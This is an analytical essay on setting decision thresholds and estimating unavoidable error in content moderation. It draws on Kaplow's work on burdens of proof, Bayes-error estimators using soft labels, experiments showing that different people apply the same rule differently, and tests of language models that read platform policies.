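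Evidence that changes a decision when both errors cost the same may not change it at a cost ratio of ten. Of the 100 identical posts described earlier, 30 were threats, and knowing who followed whom singled out 40 posts as worth flagging. Only 68% of those 40 were threats, far below the 91% required at a cost ratio of ten, so the same knowledge saves nothing. Suppose instead a reviewer who reads the surrounding conversations can identify 20 of the 30 threats with certainty. The cost of missed threats then falls from 30 to 10, a saving of 0.2 for each of the 100 reviews, so a review that costs 0.5 is still not worth doing.

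Setting aside the doubtful cases can also make a system look better than it is. In the table above, the program makes about 5,160 errors on the 995,500 cases it decides itself, an error rate of 0.5%, but it misses 77% of the violations among those cases. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) therefore sets separate limits on the share of decided innocent cases that the program flags and the share of decided violations that it misses. These limits do not depend on the base rate, as long as the cases within each group, innocent cases and violations, keep the same features. An enforcer still has to report how many cases get no decision, since a program could meet both limits by deciding almost nothing.

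Contested cases need a different test, because a program may be confident about posts that people disagree on. Villate-Castillo and colleagues let moderators choose how much predicted disagreement triggers a review. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) looked for such cases using five copies of a language model, told to emphasise different concerns, such as harm, free expression or the law. They suspected that people would disagree most where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts.

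They used the pattern of reasons and verdicts to predict which of 1,000 hate-speech items were in the quarter that human raters disagreed on most. Given one item from that quarter and one from the rest, their method ranked the more disputed item higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% for counting the copies' votes and 50% for guessing. The gain is modest, and the test measured whether people disagree, not whether a reviewer would then decide well. One reviewer adds only one more opinion to a contested case, so these cases should go to whoever has the authority to interpret the rule.

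### Milder sanctions and appeals

The harm each error does depends partly on the sanction. A warning, a short delay before a post appears, or a limit that the platform can lift the next day harms an innocent person much less than a ban, but it also achieves less against a violator. Let L be the harm that a sanction does to an innocent person and G the good it does when the person is guilty. The sanction is better than doing nothing when η, the probability of guilt, exceeds L/(L + G). A milder sanction therefore lowers the threshold only if it reduces L by a larger proportion than G. If it halves both, the threshold stays the same.

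A delay may well meet that condition. Suppose a ban has L = 10 and G = 1, as before, while a delay has L = 0.2 and G = 0.4, because it gives an angry writer time to reconsider. A delay is worthwhile when η exceeds one third. A ban is better than a delay only when η exceeds 94%, compared with 91% when a ban was the only sanction.

| Million cases, 1% violations | Ban only | Delay or ban |
|---|---|---|
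| Violators banned | 2,120 | 1,680 |
| Violators delayed | 0 | 4,110 |
| Innocent people banned | 72 | 37 |
| Innocent people delayed | 0 | 2,490 |
| Total cost | 8,600 | 7,540 |

A milder option about halves wrongful bans, but the system now interferes with 35 times as many innocent people. The calculation treats their 2,490 delays as equal to 50 wrongful bans. Someone who thinks that many small annoyances never add up to a serious injustice will favor the delay even more. But if the delays fall repeatedly on the same people, the harm may be far more than 0.2 per delay.

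Appeals lower the cost of a false accusation, but only for people who use them. Suppose half of the innocent people who are banned appeal, and all of them win. Each still loses 2 from the temporary ban and the effort of appealing, and each appeal costs the platform 0.5, so the average cost of a false accusation falls from 10 to 6.25. If a fifth of banned violators also appeal, and lose, the benefit of a correct ban falls from 1 to 0.9. The threshold then falls only from 91% to 87%, because half of the innocent people never appeal. Actual rates of appeal and success would have to be measured.

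Kaplow gives a more general formula for deciding whether to continue a case to a costly next stage. It adds the expense of proceeding against innocent people to the harm and subtracts the expense of proceeding against guilty people from the benefit. Because this expense varies from case to case, the enforcer may rightly drop a case with strong evidence that would need months of investigation and pursue a weaker one that a single question could settle.

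### When the threshold changes what people do

All of these calculations take conduct as given, although enforcers usually punish partly to discourage violations. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this changes the problem so much that a fixed standard of proof, whether 50% or 91%, has almost nothing to do with the best threshold. A lower threshold deters some harmful acts, but it also makes some people give up lawful acts that might look like violations. Kaplow calls this loss chilling. The best threshold balances the two effects:

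likelihood ratio > (lawful acts chilled × loss per act)/(harmful acts deterred × gain per act)

The numbers chilled and deterred are the numbers of acts that would stop if the expected sanction, the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, rose slightly. The threshold now depends on how many people are close to changing their minds instead of on the base rate.

In one of Kaplow's illustrations, a slightly lower threshold raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act. If the act does harm of 300, society gains about 195 each time one of them refrains. The same change might raise the expected sanction for a lawful act from 10 to 12. People who would gain between 10 and 12 from that act give it up, at a loss of about 11 each. The lower threshold is worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 lawful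 acts for each harmful one.

If chilling did not matter, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives the largest gap between hit rate and false positive rate. Kaplow derives this in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. A person deciding whether to obey compares the chance of punishment after a violation with the chance of punishment after obeying, and the gap between them is the incentive to obey. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* similarly argues that the standard of proof in common-law countries may give the strongest incentives without minimising errors. In the numerical example, a likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to the lenient threshold of 1.5, at which the system falsely accuses about seven people for each violation it catches. Few people would accept that result, which suggests that they care about more than incentives.

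A higher threshold can increase the number of false accusations. Suppose a forum wrongly removes 20% of dark jokes, and its members have become so cautious that they post only 1,000 a year. It wrongly removes 200. If it raises the threshold so that it removes only 5%, members may feel safe enough to post 10,000, and it will wrongly remove 500. Members are better off, although false accusations have more than doubled. Kaplow describes another way a higher threshold can have this effect. If it weakens deterrence, more offences occur, and the investigations that follow may draw in more innocent people.

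This feedback also makes it harder to aim at a particular posterior probability. As the threshold rises, the evidence in borderline cases gets stronger, but the share of lawful acts among all cases may rise too. An enforcer looking for the score at which 91% of cases are violations may therefore find several, or none.

Kaplow also disputes that the risk of error by itself favours milder sanctions. In the numerical example, moving the threshold from 3.03 to 3.80 reduces the hit rate from 49% to 21%. If the penalty is then made 2.3 times as heavy, violators face the same expected sanction as before, while innocent people face about a seventh of their earlier expected sanction. Heavier penalties with stricter proof can therefore deter violations as much as before, with less of a chilling effect on legitimate behaviour.

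That argument assumes that people know roughly how likely they are to be caught and weigh penalties in proportion to their size. It also assumes that a heavier penalty is available, but a platform has nothing heavier than a permanent ban, which a violator may evade by opening a new account. Kaplow acknowledges that people's aversion to risk can overturn the result, and does not claim that the heaviest penalty is best. For an online forum, where many violators act on impulse, the case for delays and warnings seems stronger.

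Kaplow's distinction between future and past conduct is more useful there. For decisions that only control what happens next, such as whether to license a drug, he accepts a rule that combines base rates with costs. Removing a post is largely such a decision, because it stops more people from seeing the post, so the rule of least expected cost fits it well. Suspending the author is partly a punishment meant to influence others, so the enforcer also has to estimate how much it deters violations and chills lawful posts. Kaplow concedes that these effects are hard to measure, but a platform could learn something by changing the threshold for suspensions in some forums and comparing how much people post, including lawful posts that resemble violations.

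## Attempts to measure the lowest achievable error

The formula for the Bayes error uses η(x), which nobody knows for real posts. The simplest way to estimate the error is to let soft labels, which record how raters split, stand in for η(x). Ishida and colleagues take a random sample of cases, keep the smaller of the soft label c and 1 − c for each, and average the results:

estimated Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c)

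Three posts with soft labels of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0 contribute 0.1, 0.4 and 0, so the estimate is their average, 17%. This method doesn't require training a classifier. If every soft label equals η(x) exactly, an estimate from 10,000 randomly chosen cases has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.7 percentage points of the true value, however complicated the cases are.

### Why a few votes give too low an estimate

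In practice, a soft label is usually the share of a small panel that votes "violation", and chance variation in that share makes the estimated error too low on average. If η is exactly one half, the unavoidable error is 50%, but five raters can't split evenly. A 3 to 2 split gives an estimate of 40%, a 4 to 1 split gives 20% and a unanimous panel gives 0%, whichever side wins. The table gives the average estimate for posts with a given η, assuming that raters vote independently and each says "violation" with probability η.

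| η | Unavoidable error | Estimate, 1 rater | Estimate, 5 raters | Estimate, 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 31% | 44% |

Ushio and colleagues prove that this kind of noise can only lower the estimate on average. The bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of raters for clear cases, but only to the square root of that number for cases where both labels are equally likely. In their example, which has 10,000 pictures with about 50 votes each, they show that the bias is at most 0.003. They calculate that the earlier guarantee allowed a bias of 0.557, which is useless because a Bayes error can never exceed 0.5. However, the example assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.0005, which already limits the bias to 0.0005 because the estimate errs only downward on average and cannot be negative. The new bound is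 more useful when the classes overlap substantially.

To remove the bias, Ishida and colleagues also need to know which verdict is more probable for each case. They average c over the cases that are probably innocent and 1 − c over those that are probably violations, so chance errors cancel. But when a post splits a panel 3 to 2, the enforcer does not know which verdict is more probable.

They also derive a version that needs only the base rate and soft labels for violations. It could suit a platform that records only violations, but those records would have to be a random sample of all violations, including those the platform missed.

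### A model that seemed to beat the limit

Ishida and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They paid online workers to label 10,000 pictures, collected about 67 votes for each, and estimated that the lowest error for separating shirts, dresses, coats and similar garments from everything else was 3.5%. An ordinary neural network had an error of 3.9% when scored against labels drawn at random from the same votes, which leaves little room for improvement. They discarded answers from anyone who finished in under 30 seconds, but some of the 3.5% may still come from carelessness, because the workers earned six or eight cents for ten pictures and the method includes their mistakes in the unavoidable error.

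A network called a Vision Transformer made errors on only 0.05% of the test pictures when sorting animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This was below the estimated Bayes error, the supposed lower limit. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had in effect memorised the test. They replaced test pictures that nearly duplicated training pictures, and also tried an entirely new test set. The network did worse, and much worse on the new set, but its error stayed below the estimated limit.

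The difference in labels explains this result. The original labels came largely from the search terms that had found the full-size photographs online. The soft labels came from about 50 people per picture, who saw only a version shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The network's error on one problem was therefore being compared with the lowest achievable error on a harder one. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the votes on the shrunken pictures, its error equalled the estimate or slightly exceeded it.

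The network also received only the shrunken pictures, yet it almost always recovered the original label. The pictures therefore contained enough information for this, but the human raters could not extract all of it. An estimate of the lowest achievable error based on people's uncertainty can be too high for a program that uses the same features better than people do.

### Correcting distorted soft labels

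Ushio and colleagues show with a simple example that calibrating the soft labels is not enough to make the estimate accurate. Suppose half of all cases are violations and the features separate them perfectly from the rest, so the Bayes error is zero. If every case gets a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, since half of the cases are violations, but the estimated error is 50%. Calibrated labels that discard information therefore bias the estimate upward, unlike small panels, which bias it downward.

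Their own correction is called isotonic calibration. It needs one trustworthy verdict for each case in addition to the distorted soft label. The method sorts cases by soft label and then finds the sequence of probabilities that fits the verdicts most closely without ever decreasing. Here it is applied to six invented posts:

| Soft label | Verdict | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Innocent | 0 |
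| 0.30 | Innocent | 0 |
| 0.40 | Violation | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | Innocent | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | Violation | 1 |
| 0.70 | Violation | 1 |

The third and fourth verdicts are in the wrong order, so the method gives both posts the average of the two. The estimated Bayes error falls from 34% to 17%. Six posts are far too few for a real estimate. The guaranteed accuracy improves slowly because halving the main part of the possible error takes about eight times as many cases.

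The correction assumes that, apart from random noise, a case with a higher η has a higher soft label, even if the labels are overconfident or underconfident. In simulations, Ushio and colleagues found that the estimates stayed almost exactly right as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order, and became less accurate as that share grew. Moderators who do not know a code word could easily violate this assumption by ranking coded threats below ordinary insults.

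### Predicting conference decisions

Peer review is closer to rule enforcement than classifying pictures of clothing is, because people judge each paper against a loose standard and someone then makes a binding decision. For ICLR, a large machine learning conference, Ishida and colleagues averaged the reviewers' scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022, and was 8.0% in 2023.

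These figures assume that each decision is effectively a random draw, with a probability set by the scores. The person deciding can also read the reviews, so a record that included them might predict the decisions better. Ushio and colleagues interpret the Bayes error as the chance that the best possible reviewer would accept a bad paper or reject a good one. This seems too strong, because the data contain no measure of quality apart from the decision. Similarly, a platform that compared its moderators' scores with its removals would learn how predictable the removals are, but not how often they are right.

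Ushio and colleagues extended the data to 32,829 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to compare ten ways of correcting soft labels. Since nobody knows the true Bayes error, they replaced a known share of the decisions with coin tosses and checked whether each estimate rose as it should. If the true Bayes error were 8%, randomising a fifth of the decisions would raise it to 16.4%. Isotonic calibration ranked fifth on the combined conference data, although it was among the best methods on most of the image and language collections. All ten methods had tiny penalties on the conference data, but the test was lenient because it penalised an estimate only for leaving a permitted range, and the top of that range was based on the error of a reviewer who rejects every paper.

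### Estimates on moderation data

No estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a platform's own rule applied to a random sample of its own posts. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) comes closest. It includes 10,753 texts that five raters each marked as offensive or not. An off-the-shelf classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen rater 33.2% of the time. Inoshita's most cautious estimate, which tries to remove careless labels, puts the lowest possible disagreement rate at 13.7%, and two other estimators put it at about 21%. By these estimates, roughly two fifths to two thirds of the classifier's errors are unavoidable. The rest may be fairly easy to reduce, since nobody had trained the classifier on these texts.

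The choice of estimator mattered even more in Inoshita's main experiment, on emotions in text, where the estimated unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. With about three raters per text, the method of Ishida and colleagues and a simplified version of the isotonic method both put the lowest achievable error at 2.7% for yes-or-no questions about single emotions, compared with 3.7% after correction for the small number of raters.

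Using a language model's scores in place of raters' votes can make the estimate of the lowest achievable error too low. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared the two on 142,658 comments. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average. The model's score would put the lowest achievable error on such a comment at 3%, while the raters' votes could put it as high as 49%. Isotonic calibration reduced the average gap between scores and votes on natural traffic from 33 percentage points to 13. It cannot correct a wrong ranking, however, and a simple word-counting program trained on the comments ranked them considerably better than the model.

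*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compares models directly with human raters, using Arabic comments that three people had checked for sexism. Where the raters split 2 to 1, the models disagreed with the majority 30% to 45% of the time, while a randomly chosen rater disagrees with it one time in three. This similarity suggests that many of the models' supposed errors reflect human disagreement. The models may still not have reached a limit, because a better model might predict which label the majority would choose.

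### What an enforcer could learn from such a number

A good estimate gives the lowest rate at which any program could disagree with a rater drawn at random from the same pool. An operator can use it to decide whether further training is worthwhile or to question a test result that looks too good. If appeals go to similar reviewers who see the same material, the estimate also indicates how often those reviewers would reverse even the best program.

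But the estimate treats disagreement among raters as overlap between violations and innocent cases, and either can occur without the other. Raters who all lack the deciding fact can still agree, which makes the lowest achievable error look too low. For example, if every rater assumes that the 100 "I'm going to kill you" posts are jokes, every soft label is 0 and the estimated error is zero instead of 30%.

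Raters may also have the relevant facts and still disagree about the rule. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which raters disagreed about whether the text was hateful or merely offensive. Raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who gave different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. These raters apparently relied on the same evidence but disagreed about when offensive text becomes hateful. The estimator counts this disagreement as unavoidable error, although a clearer rule could remove much of it.

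A single error rate also doesn't distinguish false accusations from missed violations. An enforcer who considers a false accusation ten times as bad as a missed violation can average min(c, 10(1 − c)) to estimate the lowest possible cost per case. Posts with soft labels of 0.3 and 0.7 each add 0.3 to the ordinary estimate. With unequal costs they add 0.3 and 0.7, because leaving both posts alone now has the lower expected cost.

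When violations are rare, the Bayes error is low even if the classes overlap badly. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore estimates the lowest balanced error, which is the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate. In the numerical example this is 6.7% at every base rate, so it is a clearer measure of overlap than the Bayes error. It is a poor target for enforcement, because the rule that achieves it flags every case whose η exceeds the base rate. In the example, this rule uses the lenient threshold of 1.5, and most of its accusations are false when violations are rare. The estimate becomes less certain as violations become rarer, and it was tested on images, language puzzles and conference decisions, not on moderation data.

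The isotonic method could help an enforcer separate missing facts from disagreement. Raters would vote on the words alone, and someone who had read the conversation and questioned the people involved would give one verdict on each post. For the 100 identical posts, the votes would provide no ranking, 30 of the verdicts would be "threat", and the method would correctly estimate an error of 30%. The verdicts would have to follow one settled reading of the rule and cover a random sample of posts. Investigating thousands of posts would cost far more than collecting votes, and where violations are rare, most of the posts investigated would be innocent.

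## Experiments in which different people apply the same rule

Two moderators may disagree about a post because one overlooked something, one knew more about the conversation, or they interpreted the rule differently. Enforcement records rarely show the reason. Experimenters can separate these causes by giving many people the same rule and cases, then changing one thing, such as the wording of the question.

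### One commute and 52 speeding programs

Programmers can automate the same speed limit in very different ways, even though both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that issue speeding tickets from the same data, recorded by a car on an hour-long commute. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), puts the number of possible tickets at more than 500, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any day.

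Every program received the same speeds and the same limits, so apart from programming mistakes, the differences came from how the programmers read the rule. When a sensor reads speed continuously, the programmer has to decide whether a stretch of speeding counts as one offence or many, a question that hardly arises for an officer with a speed gun. Suppose a car exceeds the limit in 500 readings, spread over 12 separate stretches, and goes more than 5 mph over in two of them. A program could reasonably issue 500 tickets, 12, two, or one for the whole trip. If it allows 10 mph over the limit, as some police officers do, it might issue none.

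The programmers were third-year students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The experimenters told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would. The experimenters concluded that programmers' readings of a law can vary widely unless a legislature or police force takes precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software.

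A strict program also penalizes drivers for speeding that they can hardly avoid. On hills, the car in the experiment exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set at the limit. When asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one of the programmers said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other said she would if she could build in an exemption for herself.

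Under any single reading of the speed limit, the Bayes error in this experiment is zero, because the two numbers determine the outcome of every case. The disagreement would therefore remain even with perfect sensors. Much of it concerns how to count offences, though, so the range from zero to 500 tickets overstates how often the programs would disagree about a simpler question, such as whether the driver deserved any ticket.

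### Asking about the facts and asking about the rule

The programmers chose their own readings, but Balagopalan and colleagues gave people a fixed rule and varied the question they had to answer about it. They invented four codes, for clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three things, such as high sugar content in a meal. None required anyone to judge intent or have specialist knowledge.

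For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or short texts and had 20 people judge every item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, raters never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three prohibited things was present, and any "yes" counted as a violation. In the rule condition, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the reasons. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

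For all four codes, the factual answers implied more violations than the direct verdicts. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. Ignoring the direction of each difference, the averages are about 20 points for meals and dogs and 10 points for clothes and comments. These averages are harder to interpret because chance alone would produce some of the difference. On an evenly split item, two groups of 20 people from the same population would differ by about 13 points on average.

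The researchers also tested each item separately. The share of items with significantly different verdicts in the two conditions ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Up to 5% of items could show a significant difference by chance, so the figure for comments is not evidence that any particular comment was affected. The evidence of an effect on comments is the average difference. The effect on individual meals is clear, and the share with significantly different verdicts was 63% among meals for which at least 20% of the factual labels differed from the majority.

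People who read the rule also learn the setting, which could explain the difference. An outfit may seem to expose a lot of skin in an office but not at a party. The researchers therefore told a third group of raters about the setting without showing them the rule. This group's answers still differed from those of people who judged violations, and for meals and dogs, knowing the setting made no significant difference. Smaller checks found no significant effect of whether raters gave their verdict before or after the reasons, or whether they were asked about compliance or violation.

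Another possible explanation is that the factual condition gave each rater three chances to say yes. Someone who wrongly said yes to 5% of such questions would find a violation in 14% of items that had none. But these errors would mostly affect clear cases, whereas significant differences were usually more common among items on which raters disagreed.

The researchers suggest that people who judge a violation give the benefit of the doubt. A wrong verdict may harm the person wearing the skirt, while a wrong answer about its length only misdescribes it. The rule of least expected cost would produce this pattern. Suppose a rater is 60% sure that a skirt is too short and considers a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation. The rater would say that the skirt is too short but not that it breaks the code, because that verdict would require being 67% sure. The experiment did not measure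 how raters weighed the two errors, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

Verdicts on violations may already include a judgment about costs. If so, an enforcer who trains a classifier on those verdicts and then raises the threshold to protect innocent people would count the same concern twice. Factual labels would avoid this but create a different problem, which the researchers demonstrated by training models on each kind of label.

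When tested on new items against people's direct verdicts, models trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on direct verdicts and produced more false accusations under all four codes. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. More data would reduce the effect of evenly spread labelling mistakes, but not the lean towards violations. For comments, switching from a small language model to a larger one raised accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on direct verdicts raised it by about 5.5%. The results for comments varied considerably between training runs, so the exact ratio between these gains is unreliable.

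### Disagreement with oneself and with others

If twenty people each judge an item once, their answers show how often people disagree with each other, but not how often the same person would give a different answer on another day. In 2021, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues introduced "disagreement deconvolution", a method that uses repeated questions to separate the two.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that raters who see a comment twice repeat their verdict 82% of the time. If each answer departs from the rater's usual opinion with probability e, independently of the other answer, the probability of a repeated verdict is (1 − e)² + e². Setting this equal to 0.82 gives e = 10%. Now suppose raters label a certain comment toxic in 26% of all answers. Some of those answers are slips by raters who usually disagree, so the share of raters who usually consider the comment toxic is (0.26 − 0.10)/(1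 − 0.20), or 20%.

The method then compares the classifier's output with each rater's stable opinion instead of with the majority. On a task of detecting toxic comments, this reduced a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Since the method first removes the estimated slips, carelessness should not explain the fall. But the method estimates slips from repeated questions, so raters who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are, and the method will count some of their slips as opinions.

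In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) studied the labels people gave to webcam pictures of Mount Fuji, according to whether the view was perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of the researchers labelled a reference set in May 2025 and relabelled 232 of the pictures in August, when they were less likely to remember their first labels. Student volunteers, who were paid by the hour, also labelled pictures from the reference set. The table compares how often the researcher's second labels and the students' labels agreed with the original ones.

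| Compared with the original labels | Same exact category | Same side of the line between good and poor views |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, three months later | 46% of 232 pictures | 89% of 161 pictures |
| The students | 49% of votes | 90% of votes |

The original annotator changed 54% of the exact labels. This figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because the first round had no category for unusable pictures, and only 161 of the 232 pictures received one of the four categories both times. If the 54% includes all of the other 71, the annotator changed about a third of the labels on the 161.

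The annotator disagreed with the earlier verdicts on whether a view was good or poor about as often as the students did. Two people with identical standards who each made mistakes about 6% of the time would disagree at the same rate, so these figures are not evidence of lasting differences of opinion on that question. In the finer categories, however, students labelled 59% of the annotator's "cloudy" pictures "obscured" and only 21% "cloudy". The same confusion appeared for every student with more than thirty votes on the reference set, so the annotator probably drew the line between the two in a different place from everyone else.

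Categories for a mountain's visibility are not rules of conduct, but they resemble the categories in many moderation policies because they divide a continuous range with phrases such as "substantial cloud overlap". A platform that grades violations by severity could run the same check by giving its moderators some of their own old cases to judge again. If their judgments agree on whether a post breaks the rule but not on its grade, the size of the penalty depends heavily on who judges the case and when.

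### Same words, different verdicts

Hate speech policies often separate hateful posts from merely offensive ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines this distinction in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three paid online workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the part reserved for testing, they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

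The paper compares three ways of training a language model on these labels. One model learned the majority's label, another learned the share of votes for each label, and a third learned to predict 106 workers' labels separately and then averaged the predictions. The table shows how often each model matched the majority and how confident it was in its mistakes on the 405 posts.

| What the model learned | Correct on undisputed posts | Correct on disputed posts | Correct on the 405 posts | Confidence when wrong on the 405 |
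|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Share of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Individual workers | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* concludes that no method of training recovers what the majority vote discarded, and that the way people label the posts must change. The low accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the test counts the majority's label as correct. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them disagree, the majority label is "hateful" 60% of the time. Even a program that knew the exact shares could match the majority on only 60% of such posts, which is about what the first two models achieved. They may already have been close to the limit, but three votes per post are too few to determine whether they were.

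The last column is more useful to an enforcer. All three models were often wrong about these posts, but the one that learned from individual workers was much less confident in its mistakes. A system that sends low-confidence cases to people would therefore catch more of that model's mistakes.

As reported earlier, pairs of workers who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words as their reasons, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This is weak evidence that they differed only in their threshold for hatred. Pairs who chose the same label overlapped no more in their highlights than pairs who chose different ones, so the highlights do little to explain why workers chose their labels. If a short post is built around one slur, nearly everyone will highlight the slur, whichever label they choose. Some of the dissenting votes may also be mistakes, since only three workers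 labelled each post.

People may also disagree because some apply a rule's wording and others its purpose. Legal philosophers often discuss this using a rule that bans vehicles from a park, an example H. L. A. Hart made famous in 1958. A car is clearly a vehicle. Roller skates are a doubtful case, but a longer definition could settle whether they count. An ambulance is a harder case because it is certainly a vehicle, but someone who thinks the rule exists to keep the park safe may deny that it breaks the rule.

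In experiments covering several legal settings, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that ordinary people can blame someone for violating the apparent intention of a law even when the person has not broken its literal terms. This suggests that more precise wording may not remove all disagreement, because some people will still judge by what they think the rule is for. Blaming someone differs from recording a violation, however, so the finding does not show that moderators would remove a post that the text of a rule allows.

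### Paid raters, invented rules and no consequences

In nearly all of these experiments, the people who applied the rule had no stake in it. Balagopalan and colleagues recruited all their raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for short tasks. They note that these workers' opinions may vary less than those of a wider population. If so, a broader group might disagree more, particularly about dress codes or offensive comments, because standards for these differ between cultures.

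The codes were also new to the raters, who had no training in them and no past cases to compare. Meta's expert reviewers, by contrast, train for a couple of months before their labels count. Such training probably reduces disagreement, so an experiment with untrained raters may exaggerate how much trained moderators would disagree. On the other hand, the invented codes deliberately left out intent and other difficult questions that real rules often include.

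The raters' verdicts did not cost anyone a job over a skirt or an apartment over a large dog, and it is unclear how real consequences would change the results. If merely imagining such harm made raters lenient, people who know they are deciding a real case might be more lenient still. But a moderator who judges hundreds of posts a day may stop thinking about the people who wrote them, and an employer who checks only for missed violations gives moderators a reason to be strict. An experiment could test the effect of real consequences by telling some trained moderators that their verdicts will take effect and telling others that the same cases are practice.

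This kind of experiment cannot show which verdict is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues treat direct verdicts as the standard because an enforcer usually wants to reproduce human judgment of violations. Someone who thinks people are too lenient towards familiar conduct might prefer the factual answers. The experiment shows that the question affects the verdict, but which question to ask depends on what the enforcer wants the rule to achieve.

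### Language models that read the rule

Unlike a classifier trained only on labels, a language model can read a rule's text, so labellers seem unnecessary. *RuleSafe-VL* tests how well models apply platforms' rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries by reading them. Experts broke the policies down into 93 elementary rules and recorded 92 relations between them. For example, an exception for posts that condemn violence may override a ban on showing it. They then prepared 2,166 cases, each with a picture and some text.

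The test covered ten models that can process both pictures and text. They did worst at identifying how the rules relate to each other. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and hit rate for each type of relation and averages the results. Some models built specifically for safety tasks scored below 7. A model that identifies both a ban and its exception, but not that the exception prevails, will remove posts that the policy allows.

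In another task, models had to say whether the evidence was enough to decide a case. A picture of an injury may be acceptable in medical teaching but not in a post meant to shock, and the picture alone may not reveal its purpose. The best score was 64.5, while guessing between two equally common answers would score about 50. Giving the models explicit rules and prompting them to reason did not consistently help. When a model decides a case without enough evidence, it in effect assumes the missing fact, and the result looks to an operator like any other verdict.

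These scores measure how well models reproduce the reading of the policies that the experts agreed on. The experts resolved their disagreements when they labeled the cases, and removed any case that stayed ambiguous. Newer models may well score higher, since models can get better at following exceptions and detecting missing facts. But even a perfect score would not show how a model handles cases on which the experts could not agree, because the test contains none.

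*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models' ratings of posts and comments with those of individual people, on scales of hatefulness, offensiveness, violence or acceptability. All four models were less certain about items on which people disagreed more, so a model's uncertainty can serve as a rough warning that a case is contested.

The warning was less reliable when a model gave a rating that no human rater had chosen. In these cases, larger models were more confident than smaller ones, so an operator who sends only uncertain cases to people would leave more of these ratings unreviewed with a larger model. Such a rating may still be reasonable. Three of the four collections had only about six raters per text, and if 10% of people would choose a rating, there is a 53% chance that none of six raters will choose it. The largest model tested had 8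 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models.

### Whether stronger models settle disagreements or only choose a side

A stronger model can settle disagreements that arise from mistakes. If one moderator overlooks an exception and another does not know a code word, a model that gets both right will be more accurate than either. The experiments give less reason to expect a stronger model to settle disagreements about where to set the threshold for a violation.

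Wawer and Chudziak provide some indirect evidence. They told five copies of the same language model to emphasise different concerns, and on 762 of 1,000 items, fewer than four copies reached the same verdict. The copies had the same abilities and knowledge, so the different instructions probably caused most of the disagreement, with some random variation. The researchers chose the items from a collection of hate speech research, and the copies would presumably disagree less often about a platform's ordinary posts.

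In one example, a post claimed that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were "destroying everything we built". The copies identified the same features, including the degrading language and the political context. Those told to focus on harm and on community norms favored removing it, while those told to focus on free expression and on the law favored keeping it. Human raters also disagreed strongly. A better model might describe the post more accurately, but someone would still have to decide which concern comes first. The post does not identify "these people", so part of the disagreement might disappear if the conversation were available.

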